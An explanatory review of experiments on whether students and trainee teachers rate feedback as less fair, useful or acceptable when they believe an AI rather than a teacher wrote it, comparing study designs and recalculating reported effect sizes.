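# How learners judge feedback they believe an AI wrote: effects on perceived fairness, usefulness and acceptance

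## What the claim is and how it is tested

Many students now seek comments on their work from large language models (LLMs), the text-generating AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Students' psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* (Yu, 2026) cites a survey of 6,960 students at four Australian universities, in which half had sought feedback from generative AI. How students receive such comments depends partly on how good the comments are, and may also depend on who the students think wrote them. Education researchers and psychologists have run experiments to separate these two effects.

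In Yu's own experiment, 52 advanced learners of Chinese at a university in China read the same short essay about smoking and public health. They also read the same comments on it, seven evaluative points and five suggestions for revision, all produced by a Chinese chatbot called Kimi. Yu told some students that an AI system had written the comments and the others that an experienced teacher had. The students then rated the comments and revised the essay. Those who believed a teacher had written the comments gave higher average ratings on all seven scales, but with so few students, none of the differences was large enough to rule out chance.

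The claim is that learners who believe an LLM wrote a piece of feedback rate it, on average, as less fair, less useful or less acceptable than they would if they believed a person had written the same words. Because the wording is the same in both cases, the claim could be true even if LLMs wrote better feedback than most teachers. The claim is about who learners believe wrote the feedback, even when they are wrong, as every student in Yu's teacher group was. It covers only their ratings, not whether students who think less of the comments go on to ignore them. The claim is contested because some experiments find no drop in ratings and at least one finds the reverse.

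"AI feedback" here means feedback that an LLM wrote; if an experiment used an older kind of program, that program is named. A source label is what researchers or teachers tell learners about who wrote the feedback, whether or not it is true. For example, one of Yu's two groups had an AI label and the other had a human label. Feedback is co-produced when a person and an AI system write it together, and some labels name both.

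### What learners rate

In this report, feedback means information given to a learner to change their thinking or behaviour and so improve learning, as Shute (2008) defines it in the review *Focus on Formative Feedback*. A large meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, which Lipnevich and Smith (2008) summarise in *Response to Assessment Feedback*, found that feedback improved performance on average but lowered it in about a third of cases.

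Several steps come between a comment and any improvement in the student's work. Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Expert or Peer?*, describe a common model of these steps. The student first judges whether the feedback is fair and useful, then has an emotional reaction to it, then forms an intention to improve or not, and finally acts. Researchers usually measure this last step, called uptake, by counting how many of the suggestions a student carries out in a revision. Ratings of fairness and usefulness matter because they measure the first step.

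The Feedback Perceptions Questionnaire gives the clearest definitions of these ratings. *Structural validity and invariance of the Feedback Perceptions Questionnaire* (Strijbos, Pat El and Narciss, 2021) tested it on 1,486 secondary-school students, who read a fictional classmate's comments on a fictional student's work and rated them as if the comments had been meant for themselves. An earlier paper by the same team, *Validation of a (peer) feedback perceptions questionnaire* (2010), prints every item. Students respond by marking a point on a line from "fully disagree" to "fully agree". Perceived fairness is whether the feedback is just, and one item reads "I would consider this feedback fair." Perceived usefulness is whether it helps, with items such as "I would consider this feedback helpful." Acceptance is whether the learner takes the feedback on board, and its items include "I would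 accept this feedback" and, scored in reverse, "I would dispute this feedback." Two further scales cover willingness to improve and the feelings the feedback arouses.

In the 2010 data, the three ratings behaved largely as parts of a single judgement, which Strijbos and colleagues called the perceived adequacy of the feedback, so a student who finds a comment useful will probably also find it fair. The usefulness items had an internal consistency of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 for fairness and only 0.55 for acceptance. A real but modest drop in acceptance is therefore easier to miss than the same drop in usefulness. In their later study, fairness strongly predicted both willingness to improve and feelings, while usefulness and acceptance were related to them in more complicated ways. If that carries over from imagined to real feedback, a loss of perceived fairness could be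 more concerning than a loss of perceived usefulness or acceptance.

Many experiments on AI feedback use other questions. Yu asked about coverage, accuracy, elaboration, utility, cost, interest and intention, while Lipnevich and Smith asked one question about accuracy and one about helpfulness. When a study finds that students rate AI feedback "lower", readers therefore need to check what the students were rating.

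Perceived fairness, usefulness and acceptance are ratings of the feedback, not of its author. Learners may also judge the author. Source credibility is how expert, honest and well-meaning they think the author is. Perceived investment is how much time, effort and care they think the author put in, and it may affect how they read the feedback. A student may think highly of a teacher and still find one comment unfair, or may doubt a chatbot's expertise but see that it is right about a missing comma. There is some experimental support for this distinction. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) review earlier work and note that when a label changed students' view of the provider, it did not consistently change their view of the feedback.

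### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Papers on AI feedback often attribute low ratings to "algorithm aversion", a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm's is at least as good. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), whose findings are narrower than the term suggests.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, 361 people played the part of a business-school admissions officer. They used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how well past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model built on the same data also made forecasts. Before the paid part of the task, the researchers split participants into four groups. One saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, one made its own forecasts and saw how those turned out, one did both and one did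 neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. Human forecasters made 15 to 29 percent more error than the model in the admissions task, and 90 to 97 percent more in a second task, ranking American states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing a human forecaster make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one of the four studies that tested this. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person after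 seeing both make mistakes.

In the earlier study, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point this out in *Algorithm appreciation* and complain that other researchers nonetheless cite the study as proof of a general aversion to algorithms.

Their own six experiments point the other way. In the first, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth) and guessed again. Half read that the advice came from other participants, half that it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the first guess and the advice:

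$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

Someone who first estimates 143 pounds and then changes the estimate to 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, a weight of 0.45. That was the average weight people gave to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm. The average for advice labeled as human was 0.30, which would have moved the same person only to 149. Logg and colleagues used the term "algorithm appreciation" for giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm. They found it again when people forecast the chart positions of songs, and even when people predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected aversion to the algorithm.

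The appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did.

It is unclear how much of this applies to a student reading comments on an essay. Both lines of research concern forecasts and numerical advice, which can be checked against a right answer. Logg and colleagues suggest that people may be more comfortable with algorithms when such an answer exists. A comment like "Your second paragraph loses the thread" can't be checked that way, and accepting it means admitting a fault in one's own work. The human advice in Logg's experiments also came from a crowd of other participants, whereas human feedback in a feedback experiment is usually attributed to a teacher, who has training and authority.

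### An experiment from before language models

The best-known precedent involving students' own work is an experiment that Lipnevich and Smith reported in 2008, with 464 students in introductory psychology courses at two American universities. As a graded part of the course, each student wrote a 500-word essay on theories of motivation, then returned a week later to see the marked essay and revise it. One group got no detailed feedback. A second group got detailed comments and believed that the course instructor had written them. A third got equivalent comments and believed that "an intelligent computer system" had written them. Within each group, some students also saw a grade for their first draft, and some got a line of praise.

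Neither label was quite accurate, because the comments on grammar and style came from e-rater, an automated essay scorer made by the testing organisation ETS, while people had prepared the standard comments on content. The two sets of comments also differed in wording, although later papers often call them identical. The instructor's version used the student's first name and showed a clip-art professor in the corner of the screen, while the computer's version used no names and showed a picture of a computer. The instructor's comments were firmer too, with "is a fragment" where the computer's had "may be a fragment". These differences, rather than the label itself, could explain some of the gap in ratings.

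Students rated the instructor's comments as more accurate than the computer's, at 5.95 on average against 5.33, and as more helpful, at 6.06 against 5.44. Whether a difference of 0.62 is large depends on how much students' ratings vary. The usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores. For accuracy, the spread (the standard deviation) was 1.07 in the instructor group and 1.42 in the computer group, or about 1.26 when combined, which gives a d of 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A medium effect still leaves a lot of overlap. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a student picked at random from the instructor group would rate the comments higher than a student picked from the computer group about 64 times in 100. For helpfulness, d was 0.46. Both effects are close in size to that of the algorithm label in Logg's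 weight-guessing experiment, where d was 0.42, but that effect favored the algorithm.

On the final essays, however, students who received detailed comments from either source scored much higher than those who did not, and Lipnevich and Smith found no overall difference in scores between the instructor and computer groups. The label also had no detectable effect on students' motivation, mood or confidence in their work.

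The believed source of the comments did matter in combination with a grade. Among students who believed the instructor had commented, those who saw no grade for their draft scored 82.7 out of 100 on the revision, and those who saw one scored 79.6. In the computer group, scores were about 80 or 81 with or without a grade. The pattern was strongest among students whose first drafts were weak. With the instructor label, these students scored 77.2 if they saw no grade and 72.1 if they saw one, while with the computer label they scored 72.1 without a grade and 75.5 with one. These last results are uncertain because each group had only about 20 students, but they suggest that students may find a poor mark easier to accept from a computer.

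Later papers tend to report only half of the experiment's results. Yu cites the lower ratings of computer feedback, while Vu and colleagues cite the finding that the source had little effect on performance. Both summaries are accurate, but each gives the reader a quite different idea of what happened.

Two weeks after the experiment, Lipnevich and Smith held six discussion groups with 49 students and asked, among other things, whether they had trusted their feedback and found it fair (*I really need feedback to learn*, 2009). One student in an instructor group was struck that the instructor had done the work at all: "Like, he read all of the essays!" Students there who had seen a disappointing grade took it personally. One got "kind of mad" at the instructor, and another felt they had let him down. Vu and colleagues recount that some students who believed a computer had praised them dismissed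 the praise because they supposed the program gave everybody the same compliment. The experimenter led these discussions and the students earned course credit for coming, so their remarks can only suggest why the label might matter.

An older result on feedback about people's own work conflicts with the lower ratings. In a 1988 workplace study by Earley, which Lipnevich and Smith describe, employees who processed magazine subscriptions trusted feedback more, and performed better, when it came from a computer than when identical feedback came from their supervisor. This may be because a supervisor can have motives that a computer lacks.

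### Four designs

Research on LLM feedback uses four main designs.

In a label-swap experiment, researchers give everyone the same feedback and vary only the source label, at random, as Yu did.

In a disclosure experiment, people rate feedback before and after they learn its source. According to Vu and colleagues, Nazaretsky and colleagues used this design with real feedback from humans and AI.

In a guessed-source study, the feedback has no label. Learners infer from the text who wrote it, and researchers compare ratings across those guesses. Jacobsen and colleagues did this with 273 trainee teachers, who each read one of 30 messages written by an expert, a fellow student or an LLM.

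In a blind comparison, learners rate or use real human and real AI feedback without anyone telling them which is which.

The designs have different weaknesses and do not all test the same thing. The label-swap experiment tests the claim most directly, because learners read the same feedback under randomly assigned labels. A blind comparison removes the labels, so it measures how learners judge the feedback itself. Vu and colleagues describe a Java programming course in which Er and colleagues found that students rated an instructor's feedback as more useful than GPT-4's without knowing the source of either. This result counts against GPT-4's comments in that course, but it is not evidence of prejudice against AI, because the students did not know an AI was involved.

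## The view that learners distrust feedback because an AI wrote it

The most common explanation for lower ratings is that learners distrust AI as an author. Students who need feedback can't always tell a good comment from a bad one, so they have to judge comments partly by who wrote them. If an experienced lecturer writes that the second paragraph strays from the argument, a student has some reason to believe it before rereading the paragraph. The student has less reason to believe the same comment if they think its author knows little about essays or doesn't care whether the comment is right.

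Jacobsen and colleagues point to an "expertise heuristic", a mental shortcut in which an author's apparent expertise shapes people's opinion of a message more than it should. People make such judgements quickly, and the reasons they give afterwards are not always the real ones. A student might sincerely complain that a comment is vague when they gave it a low rating mainly because it was labelled "AI".

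Students can also give reasons for distrusting AI. In *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback* (2024), a news article from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, the researcher Tanya Nazaretsky recalls that many students in her experiments said "the AI doesn't know me as a person". They thought that an AI has access only to what is in the system and misses other things that matter for learning. If so, giving its feedback a low rating can be sensible, because an author who knows less about a student is more likely to give unsuitable advice, and a student who can't check the advice may allow for that.

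If learners distrust feedback because an AI wrote it, they should rate an AI author as less credible than a human one, and their ratings of a comment should fall when they find out that an AI wrote it. The fall should be larger among learners who have a lower opinion of AI. A comment should also get higher ratings under an expert's name than under a fellow student's, because expertise is a better guide to quality.

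### How credible learners find an AI author

Several experiments have asked students about the feedback's author as well as the feedback itself. Abendschein, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Credibility and altered communication styles of AI graders in the classroom*, showed 155 students a paragraph with written feedback and randomly told each student that either a human or an AI had graded it. Students found both graders credible but rated the AI lower on goodwill, meaning how much the grader seemed to care. Vu and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, report that students also rated the human grader higher on competence and trustworthiness.

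In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots* (2025), Brummernhenrich, Paulus and Jucks had 284 university students read a dialogue in which another student received feedback. A label attributed the feedback to either a chatbot or a human teacher, and the wording was either polite or direct. Students then rated the feedback giver's expertise, integrity and benevolence. They rated the chatbot as less benevolent than the teacher, which the researchers had not expected. Polite wording raised benevolence ratings. Similarly, in a study of 222 students by Abendschein's team, students saw more goodwill in an AI grader when it wrote in a warmer, more personal style.

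In *Quality counts?*, an experiment with 173 university students, students likewise trusted a feedback provider less when it was labelled an LLM than when it was labelled an educator, although they rated better feedback more highly under both labels. In a large survey by Henderson and colleagues, which Vu's team also describes, students found AI and teacher feedback helpful but trusted the teacher's much more. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus, however, found more trust in an AI provider than in a human one, particularly in its expertise.

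Most of this evidence supports the claim that students see an AI author as less credible, but it gives less support to the claim that they see it as less expert. Where the affected part of credibility is reported, it is most consistently goodwill. That is a problem for the expertise heuristic, because a student could doubt that a chatbot cares about anyone and still expect it to be right about punctuation. Low goodwill could lower ratings in some other way, for instance if students suspect that an indifferent author has been careless, but researchers would have to show that separately.

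### Ratings before and after students learn the source

A drop in the author's credibility matters for this view only if it also lowers learners' opinion of the comments. Nazaretsky, Mejia‐Domenzain and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gives Feedback Matters*, tested this with 472 students from a range of programmes and levels. The students evaluated real feedback in their own courses, some from people and some from generative AI, then evaluated it again after learning which was which.

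Because the feedback was real, the human and AI comments differed in wording as well as in source. If students preferred the human comments in either rating, that might be because those comments were better. The change between the two ratings is more informative, because the comments stayed the same and only the students' knowledge of who wrote them changed.

Once students knew the source, they rated the AI feedback lower than before and preferred the human feedback more strongly. They also rated the AI as a significantly less credible provider. According to Vu and colleagues, ratings fell most clearly on genuineness, meaning how authentic and sincere the feedback seemed. The pattern held across academic levels, genders and fields of study, so a few sceptical groups can't explain it.

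*AI or Human?* (Nazaretsky, Mejia and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference paper by the same team, reports what 457 students could tell from the text alone. Before learning who or what wrote the feedback, the students saw no difference in quality or friendliness between the human and AI versions, according to EPFL's account. When asked to guess which was which, 274 students (60 percent) were right, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Students found the AI easier to spot in feedback on coding projects than on short logical proofs.

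After learning who wrote the feedback, students lowered their scores for the AI or raised them for the human. Tanja Käser, who heads the laboratory, concluded in EPFL's article that students distrust the AI. The lowered scores do suggest distrust, but the raised scores are weaker evidence of it, because a student can be pleased to learn that a person wrote the comments without thinking any worse of the AI. Both changes widen the gap between human and AI scores, so a measure of preference alone can't distinguish them.

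*GenAI or Teacher?*, a paper presented at a conference in Los Angeles in April 2026, reports an experiment in which 73 university students rated feedback before and after learning whether AI or a teacher wrote it. They rated the AI and teacher feedback similarly at first. After learning the source, they lowered their ratings of the AI feedback and raised their ratings of the teacher feedback.

Disclosure experiments have a weakness that label-swap experiments mostly avoid. Students who rate a comment, learn that an AI wrote it and then rate it again can guess what the researchers are studying. Some may change their ratings because they think they are supposed to. Others may stick to their first ratings to look consistent, which would hide a real effect. It is hard to say which tendency is stronger.

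*Can students judge like experts?* (Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser, 2026), another paper by the Lausanne group, gives the most direct support for the credibility explanation. The researchers developed a rubric for the teaching quality of feedback and applied it to 979 pieces of human and AI feedback. The two kinds were of comparable quality, and both were weak at helping students think about how they learn. The researchers also compared the expert assessments with ratings of the same feedback by 472 science and engineering students. The students' ratings depended largely on how credible they thought the provider was, and much less on the quality the experts found.

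The distrust view predicts this, but a strong link between two ratings by the same student does not show which one influenced the other. Students who like a set of comments may think better of whoever wrote them, and a student who rates generously will give both high marks. The other half of the finding is harder to explain in these ways, because the experts judged quality separately and the students' ratings largely did not follow the experts' judgments.

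### Comments from a teaching assistant, an AI system or both

*Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) followed the same procedure and added co-produced feedback. Nazaretsky was one of the researchers, so the experiment is not a fully independent check on the Lausanne results. It has the advantage of reporting averages for every rating.

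The team recruited 91 psychology students from two statistics courses at a British university and analysed the responses of 82. Each student saw their own answer to an assignment next to three sets of comments on it. A teaching assistant had written one set as part of the course, where each assistant had about 30 students. Anthropic's LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written another. For the third, co-produced set, the researchers told Claude to improve the teaching assistant's comments where necessary while keeping their main message, and it altered all of them.

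Students rated each set of feedback, from 1 to 5, on how strongly they associated it with eight words. The usefulness scale combined "relevant", "informative" and "applicable"; the objectivity scale combined "precise", "fair" and "factual"; and the genuineness scale combined "authentic" and "sincere". Perceived fairness was therefore measured by only one of the three words on the objectivity scale. The researchers then revealed the sources and asked for the ratings again.

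| Rating | Author | Before disclosure | After disclosure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | AI | 4.12 | 4.03 | −0.09 |
| | Co-produced | 4.03 | 3.99 | −0.04 |
| | Teaching assistant | 3.17 | 3.25 | +0.08 |
| Objectivity | AI | 4.11 | 4.01 | −0.10 |
| | Co-produced | 4.07 | 4.08 | +0.01 |
| | Teaching assistant | 3.31 | 3.39 | +0.08 |
| Genuineness | AI | 4.11 | 3.67 | −0.44 |
| | Co-produced | 3.82 | 3.84 | +0.02 |
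| | Teaching assistant | 3.19 | 3.32 | +0.13 |

Before they knew the sources, students clearly preferred the AI and co-produced comments to the teaching assistant's. Students who knew that an AI had written the comments still rated the comments themselves above the teaching assistant's on all three scales, although Zhang and colleagues write that students showed "a strong bias against AI" after disclosure. The AI's lead in usefulness shrank from 0.95 to 0.78 points, and the only statistically significant change was the fall in the genuineness ratings of the AI comments.

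Students had found the teaching assistant's comments the least useful, but they rated the assistant the most credible author after learning who wrote each set of comments. Asked how trustworthy, reliable and ethical each author was, they gave the teaching assistant an average of 4.18, the human and AI together 4.04, and the AI alone 3.28. Zhang and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 1.21 for the gap between human and AI. Dividing the difference of 0.90 by the standard deviation of 0.84, which was the same for both, gives 1.07. Both figures are large.

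These results support only part of the distrust view. Students rated the AI as far less credible, by almost a whole point, but their ratings of its comments' usefulness and objectivity fell by a tenth of a point or less. If students used credibility as a shortcut for judging quality, those ratings should have fallen further. A defender of the view could reply that students formed an opinion of the comments before they learned the source. The shortcut might have more influence on students who see the source first, as they normally do.

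The fall in genuineness ratings could also have other explanations. Between the first and second ratings, students answered 21 questions about AI in education, seven of them on perceived obstacles, and then tried to guess which comments came from an AI. That may have put some of them in a critical mood. Rating the feedback twice can't be the cause, because ratings of the other two sets barely changed. The wording may also have contributed, because "sincere" normally describes someone who means what they write. A student who learns that no person wrote "great effort" might therefore lower that rating while trusting the AI's statistics as much as before.

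The results for co-produced feedback suggest that adding a person to the label removes most of the penalty. Students trusted the human and AI together almost as much as the teaching assistant alone, and their ratings of the co-produced comments stayed about the same after disclosure, even though Claude had rewritten every one. Zhang and colleagues think students discounted the AI's share of the work. The benefit for the comments themselves was small, however. After disclosure, they scored only 0.17 points higher than the AI comments on genuineness, and about the same on usefulness and objectivity.

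If the view is right, students who think better of AI should also penalise it less, and the evidence for this is more favourable. Students who considered AI useful in education gave the AI higher credibility ratings, while this attitude made no clear difference to their ratings of the other two authors. Longer use of AI for study was associated with higher credibility ratings, and longer use of AI in general with lower ones, but neither pattern differed reliably between authors. The data don't show that students with long general experience of AI were any harder on the AI than on the teaching assistants, so their lower ratings do not look like the reaction of the forecasters in Dietvorst's experiments, who lost faith in a machine after watching it make mistakes.

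### Random labels, with teachers as the raters

An experiment by Mertens and colleagues (2025) comes closer to a clean test, although its raters were teachers, not learners. As Jacobsen and colleagues describe it, the researchers randomly labelled AI-written messages as the work of a teacher or an AI. Teachers rated the AI-labelled version as less credible, less useful and less fair, and 73 percent preferred the message with the teacher label. Explaining how an LLM produces its output did not change their ratings.

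An AI wrote all the messages and the labels were assigned at random, so neither better writing by human authors nor readers attributing messages they disliked to an AI can explain the result. Ratings fell for the comments as well as for their author, including ratings of usefulness, which hardly changed in Zhang's experiment. If students react as these teachers did, the distrust view is well supported.

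There are reasons to doubt that learners distrust feedback because an AI wrote it. The experiment shows that an AI label can lower ratings of identical messages among teachers, even though they know more than students about what good feedback looks like and ought to depend less on the label. But writing feedback is part of a teacher's job, so teachers may have a professional interest in finding fault with feedback labelled as AI-written. Students have less at stake in who writes feedback and more at stake in whether it helps them. The experiment doesn't establish how large the effect is among learners.

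### When learners guess the source

Students now receive many comments without a reliable label saying who wrote them, and they form their own ideas about the source. Jacobsen and colleagues studied the guesses of 273 trainee teachers. They count as learners here because they were bachelor's students at a German university who received feedback and revised a piece of work, though the work was not their own.

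Each trainee read a learning goal for a mathematics lesson, which was to recognise right-angled triangles and understand Pythagoras's theorem. The goal contained three deliberate mistakes, such as packing several goals into one statement. The trainee then read one feedback message about the goal. Experts, peers (advanced students on a teaching degree) and ChatGPT-4 had each supplied ten of the messages, following the same written instructions. The trainee guessed which kind of author had written the message, rated it from 1 to 10 on the Feedback Perceptions Questionnaire, and rewrote the learning goal.

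Trainees were poor at guessing who had written their feedback. They correctly identified the source of 46 percent of peer messages, 40 percent of expert messages and 36 percent of LLM messages, while random guessing among the three options would give 33 percent. Of the 85 trainees who received LLM feedback, 31 identified it, 31 thought a peer had written it and 23 thought an expert had. Trainees seem to have judged by length, since the messages they credited to an expert were on average about 39 words longer than those they credited to an LLM.

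Trainees' ratings differed widely according to who they believed had written the messages. Messages that an LLM had written received the highest average usefulness rating of the three sources (7.52), but messages that trainees believed an LLM had written received the lowest (5.87).

That comparison mixes messages of different quality, so Jacobsen and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for quality, age and gender. The result they emphasise for usefulness is an interaction of 1.82 points. It is easy to mistake this for the amount by which ratings of LLM feedback rise when a reader credits it to a person. The model takes peer feedback as its baseline, and a wrong guess about peer feedback went with a usefulness rating 0.27 points lower. The interaction is the extra difference that a wrong guess makes when the feedback comes from an LLM. The difference for LLM feedback is therefore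 the sum of the two numbers:

$$-0.27 + 1.82 = 1.55$$

The same calculation for the other ratings gives these results. The last column shows each difference divided by the standard deviation among trainees who received LLM feedback.

| Rating | Wrong guess, peer feedback | Extra for LLM feedback | Difference for LLM feedback | Standard deviation | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
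| Usefulness | −0.27 | 1.82 | 1.55 | 2.10 | 0.7 |
| Fairness | −0.24 | 1.29 | 1.05 | 1.64 | 0.6 |
| Acceptance | −0.04 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.89 | 0.6 |

Trainees who thought a person had written an LLM's message rated it 1 to 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale than trainees who recognised that an LLM had written it. These differences are larger than those in Lipnevich and Smith's experiment, which were a little under half a standard deviation.

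The size of the differences calls for caution because trainees were not randomly assigned their beliefs about who wrote the message. A trainee who finds a message cold or unhelpful may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it, whereas the distrust view requires the belief to come first and lower the trainee's opinion. Trainees also had to guess who wrote the message before rating it, which may have strengthened the link between the two answers.

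Jacobsen and colleagues accept that their results on trainees' guesses about authorship are correlational. However, they argue that the direction of causation is not in doubt when they compare only trainees who received LLM messages, since all of these messages came from the same pool and the analysis allows for quality. This argument goes too far because the pool held ten different messages, and the quality coding, which scored each message from 0 to 2 in nine categories, can't capture everything a reader might like or dislike. Even two trainees who read the same message may react to it differently, and the one who likes it less may therefore suspect that a machine wrote it. A stronger test would randomly assign what trainees are told about the author, as Mertens and colleagues did with teachers.

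*AI or Human?* has the same difficulty. Nazaretsky and colleagues found that students who failed to identify the sources tended to rate the AI feedback higher, while those who succeeded preferred the human feedback. Distrust could explain this, but so could some students' skill at noticing weaknesses in AI comments, which would help them identify those comments and also lead them to rate the comments lower. Zhang and colleagues' students were about as bad as the trainee teachers at identifying the AI comments (32 of 82 succeeded). That study found no link between correct guesses and ratings.

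If the distrust came from trainees using a writer's expertise as a shortcut for judging feedback, they should have rated LLM messages higher when they credited them to an expert than when they credited them to a fellow student. Jacobsen and colleagues predicted that feedback perceived as expert would be rated highest, but it wasn't. Among trainees who received LLM feedback, those who thought a peer had written it rated its usefulness 1.22 points higher than those who recognised the LLM, and those who thought an expert had written it rated it 1.00 points higher. The 1.00-point difference could be due to chance, and the peer and expert ratings do not differ reliably from each other.

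The researchers explain this with social identity theory, which describes how people favour groups they belong to. Readers may treat all human authors as members of their own group and AI as an outsider. In that case, the "AI" label lowers ratings because it marks the author as an outsider, and the author's expertise matters little. The theory fits the comparison between experts and peers, and it would also fit the low goodwill ratings in the experiments by Abendschein's and Brummernhenrich's teams. However, the evidence is thin because only 23 trainees were in the group that credited the feedback to an expert. An experiment that randomly labelled the same message "fellow student", "professor" or "AI" would test the theory much better.

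Whatever lowered the ratings did not visibly affect the revisions. Trainees corrected 103 of the 198 mistakes that LLM messages pointed out to them, or 52 percent, compared with 45 percent for expert messages and 42 percent for peer messages. Among the factors Jacobsen and colleagues tested, only the coded quality of the message clearly predicted these corrections. The trainees' guesses about the source and their ratings of the feedback made no detectable difference, although the analysis covered only 160 people and explained little of the variation between them.

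The task probably encouraged this result. The researchers told trainees to follow the feedback's suggestions rather than their own ideas, and kept the feedback on the screen while the trainees wrote. Trainees who thought little of the feedback therefore had little opportunity to ignore it, unlike a student revising an essay at home.

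## The view that the quality of the message matters more than the label

In Jacobsen's experiment, trainees who got better feedback corrected more mistakes, whoever they thought had written it. Some researchers believe that ratings follow the same pattern, with learners mainly judging the content of the feedback. In their view, a source label may change what learners think of the author but has much less effect on what they think of the comments.

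One reason to expect the quality of feedback to matter more than its label is that students can usually check the comments against their own essays. If a comment is that the third paragraph repeats the second, the student can reread both. If another offers a better version of a clumsy sentence, the student can try it out. The label should matter more for comments that are hard to check, such as a verdict that the whole argument is thin.

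People who hold this view can accept that students distrust AI. They disagree with the distrust view mostly about how much the AI label affects students' judgments. They can point to Zhang's finding that students thought an AI much less credible than a teaching assistant but barely changed their minds about how useful its comments were.

"Quality" can mean what experts look for in feedback or whatever students like, perhaps a friendly tone or a clear layout. Nazaretsky, Gabbay and Käser found that students' ratings mostly did not follow experts' assessments of the same feedback. This is evidence against the view if quality means what experts look for, but it is compatible with the broader claim that students respond to the message, because they may be responding to other features of it.

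### Changing the quality and the label together

To compare the effects of the label and message quality, researchers have to vary both in one experiment. Ruwe and Kuklick did so in *Quality counts?*, published in January 2026. Their 2×2 design crossed the label (educator or LLM) with message quality (low or high), which made four combinations. This design can show whether each factor matters and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

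The low-quality message contained an evaluation of the student's performance and a definition. The high-quality message also contained worked examples and references to the text. Each student rated messages of both qualities but saw only one of the two labels.

Students preferred the high-quality feedback under either label, but they trusted the provider less when the feedback was labelled as coming from an LLM. Ruwe and Kuklick conclude that students were biased in how they saw the provider but not in how they processed the message, and that quality seems to be "the more crucial factor" in students' opinions of both the message and the provider.

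Their conclusion about the provider gives more reason to doubt the Lausanne group's evidence for distrust. If better messages make students think more highly of whoever wrote them, some of the link between credibility and ratings exists because the comments affect how credible their author seems.

The claim that students processed the messages without bias is less secure. In an invented example, students give the low-quality message 6 points and the high-quality message 8 under an educator's name, but 5 and 7 under an LLM's. Quality has the same two-point effect under both labels, but the LLM label lowers each score by one point. Students could therefore prefer better feedback under both labels and still be biased against AI feedback, whether it is good or bad.

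Such an experiment also cannot easily show that quality matters more than the label. The researchers choose how bad the low-quality message is, and a sufficiently poor message would make almost any label look unimportant. The design further favored quality because every student saw both a thin message and a full one, but only one label, either educator or LLM. People often notice a difference more when they see both versions, so an experiment that showed each student both labels and only one quality might have made the label look more important.

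### Telling students about the author

Another 2×2 experiment seems at first to contradict the view that learners distrust AI feedback. In *Embracing LLM Feedback*, Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus (2024) report that students trusted an LLM more than an educator. The 169 participants, all German-speaking students training to be teachers, each looked at a screenshot of another learner receiving feedback on the structure of an argumentative text. In half of the conditions, the feedback came from an educator and the screen resembled a university's learning platform. In the other half, it came from an LLM and the screen resembled ChatGPT.

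The second factor was "provider information", a short description of the feedback's author at the top of the screenshot. The LLM's description was a non-technical text about how the system performs, and the educator's was about that person's expertise. The other two groups saw no description but still knew whether the author was an educator or an LLM. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus reasoned that anonymous feedback is rarely practical, since students know who teaches them, and that giving more information about the author might reduce bias better than hiding the author's identity.

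These are the average scores for the two ratings that changed most clearly with the description:

| Rating | Author | No description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the feedback (1 to 10) | Educator | 8.06 | 8.06 |
| | LLM | 7.07 | 8.25 |
| Expertise of the author (1 to 7) | Educator | 2.19 | 2.31 |
| | LLM | 3.34 | 2.62 |

Without a description, students rated the LLM's feedback about a point less fair, a medium-sized difference (d = 0.53). Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus write that students given a description saw the LLM's feedback as fairer, but the remaining gap of 0.19 points could easily be due to chance.

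The expertise scores are the main evidence that students trusted the LLM more, but it is unclear how to interpret them. As the researchers describe the questionnaire, students rated the author between pairs of opposite words, such as "professional" and "unprofessional" for expertise, with 1 for the favourable word and 7 for the unfavourable one. A higher score therefore means less trust, unless the researchers reversed the scores before averaging them, which they don't mention doing. If they didn't, the LLM's score of 3.34 means that students considered it less expert than the educator.

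Other results in the same article make it more likely that low scores mean trust. If high scores meant trust, an average of 2.19 would mean that students thought the educator quite unprofessional, yet they gave the educator's feedback 8 out of 10 for fairness. Students who felt better about the feedback also had lower scores on all three parts of the trust questionnaire, which would be odd if low scores meant distrust. Similarly, students with more "feedback literacy", meaning skill in understanding and using feedback, liked the feedback more but had lower trust scores. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus suggest that these students judge feedback more independently of its author, but the result doesn't need that explanation if low scores mean trust.

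Only the original data could show whether students in the experiment trusted AI more than educators or less. Until someone checks the data, the experiment is poor evidence that students trust AI more. Ruwe and Mayweg-Paus also cite a 2023 experiment of their own, in which people found an AI system more trustworthy than humans after a first interaction. They treat it as confirmation but don't give the averages a reader would need to judge it.

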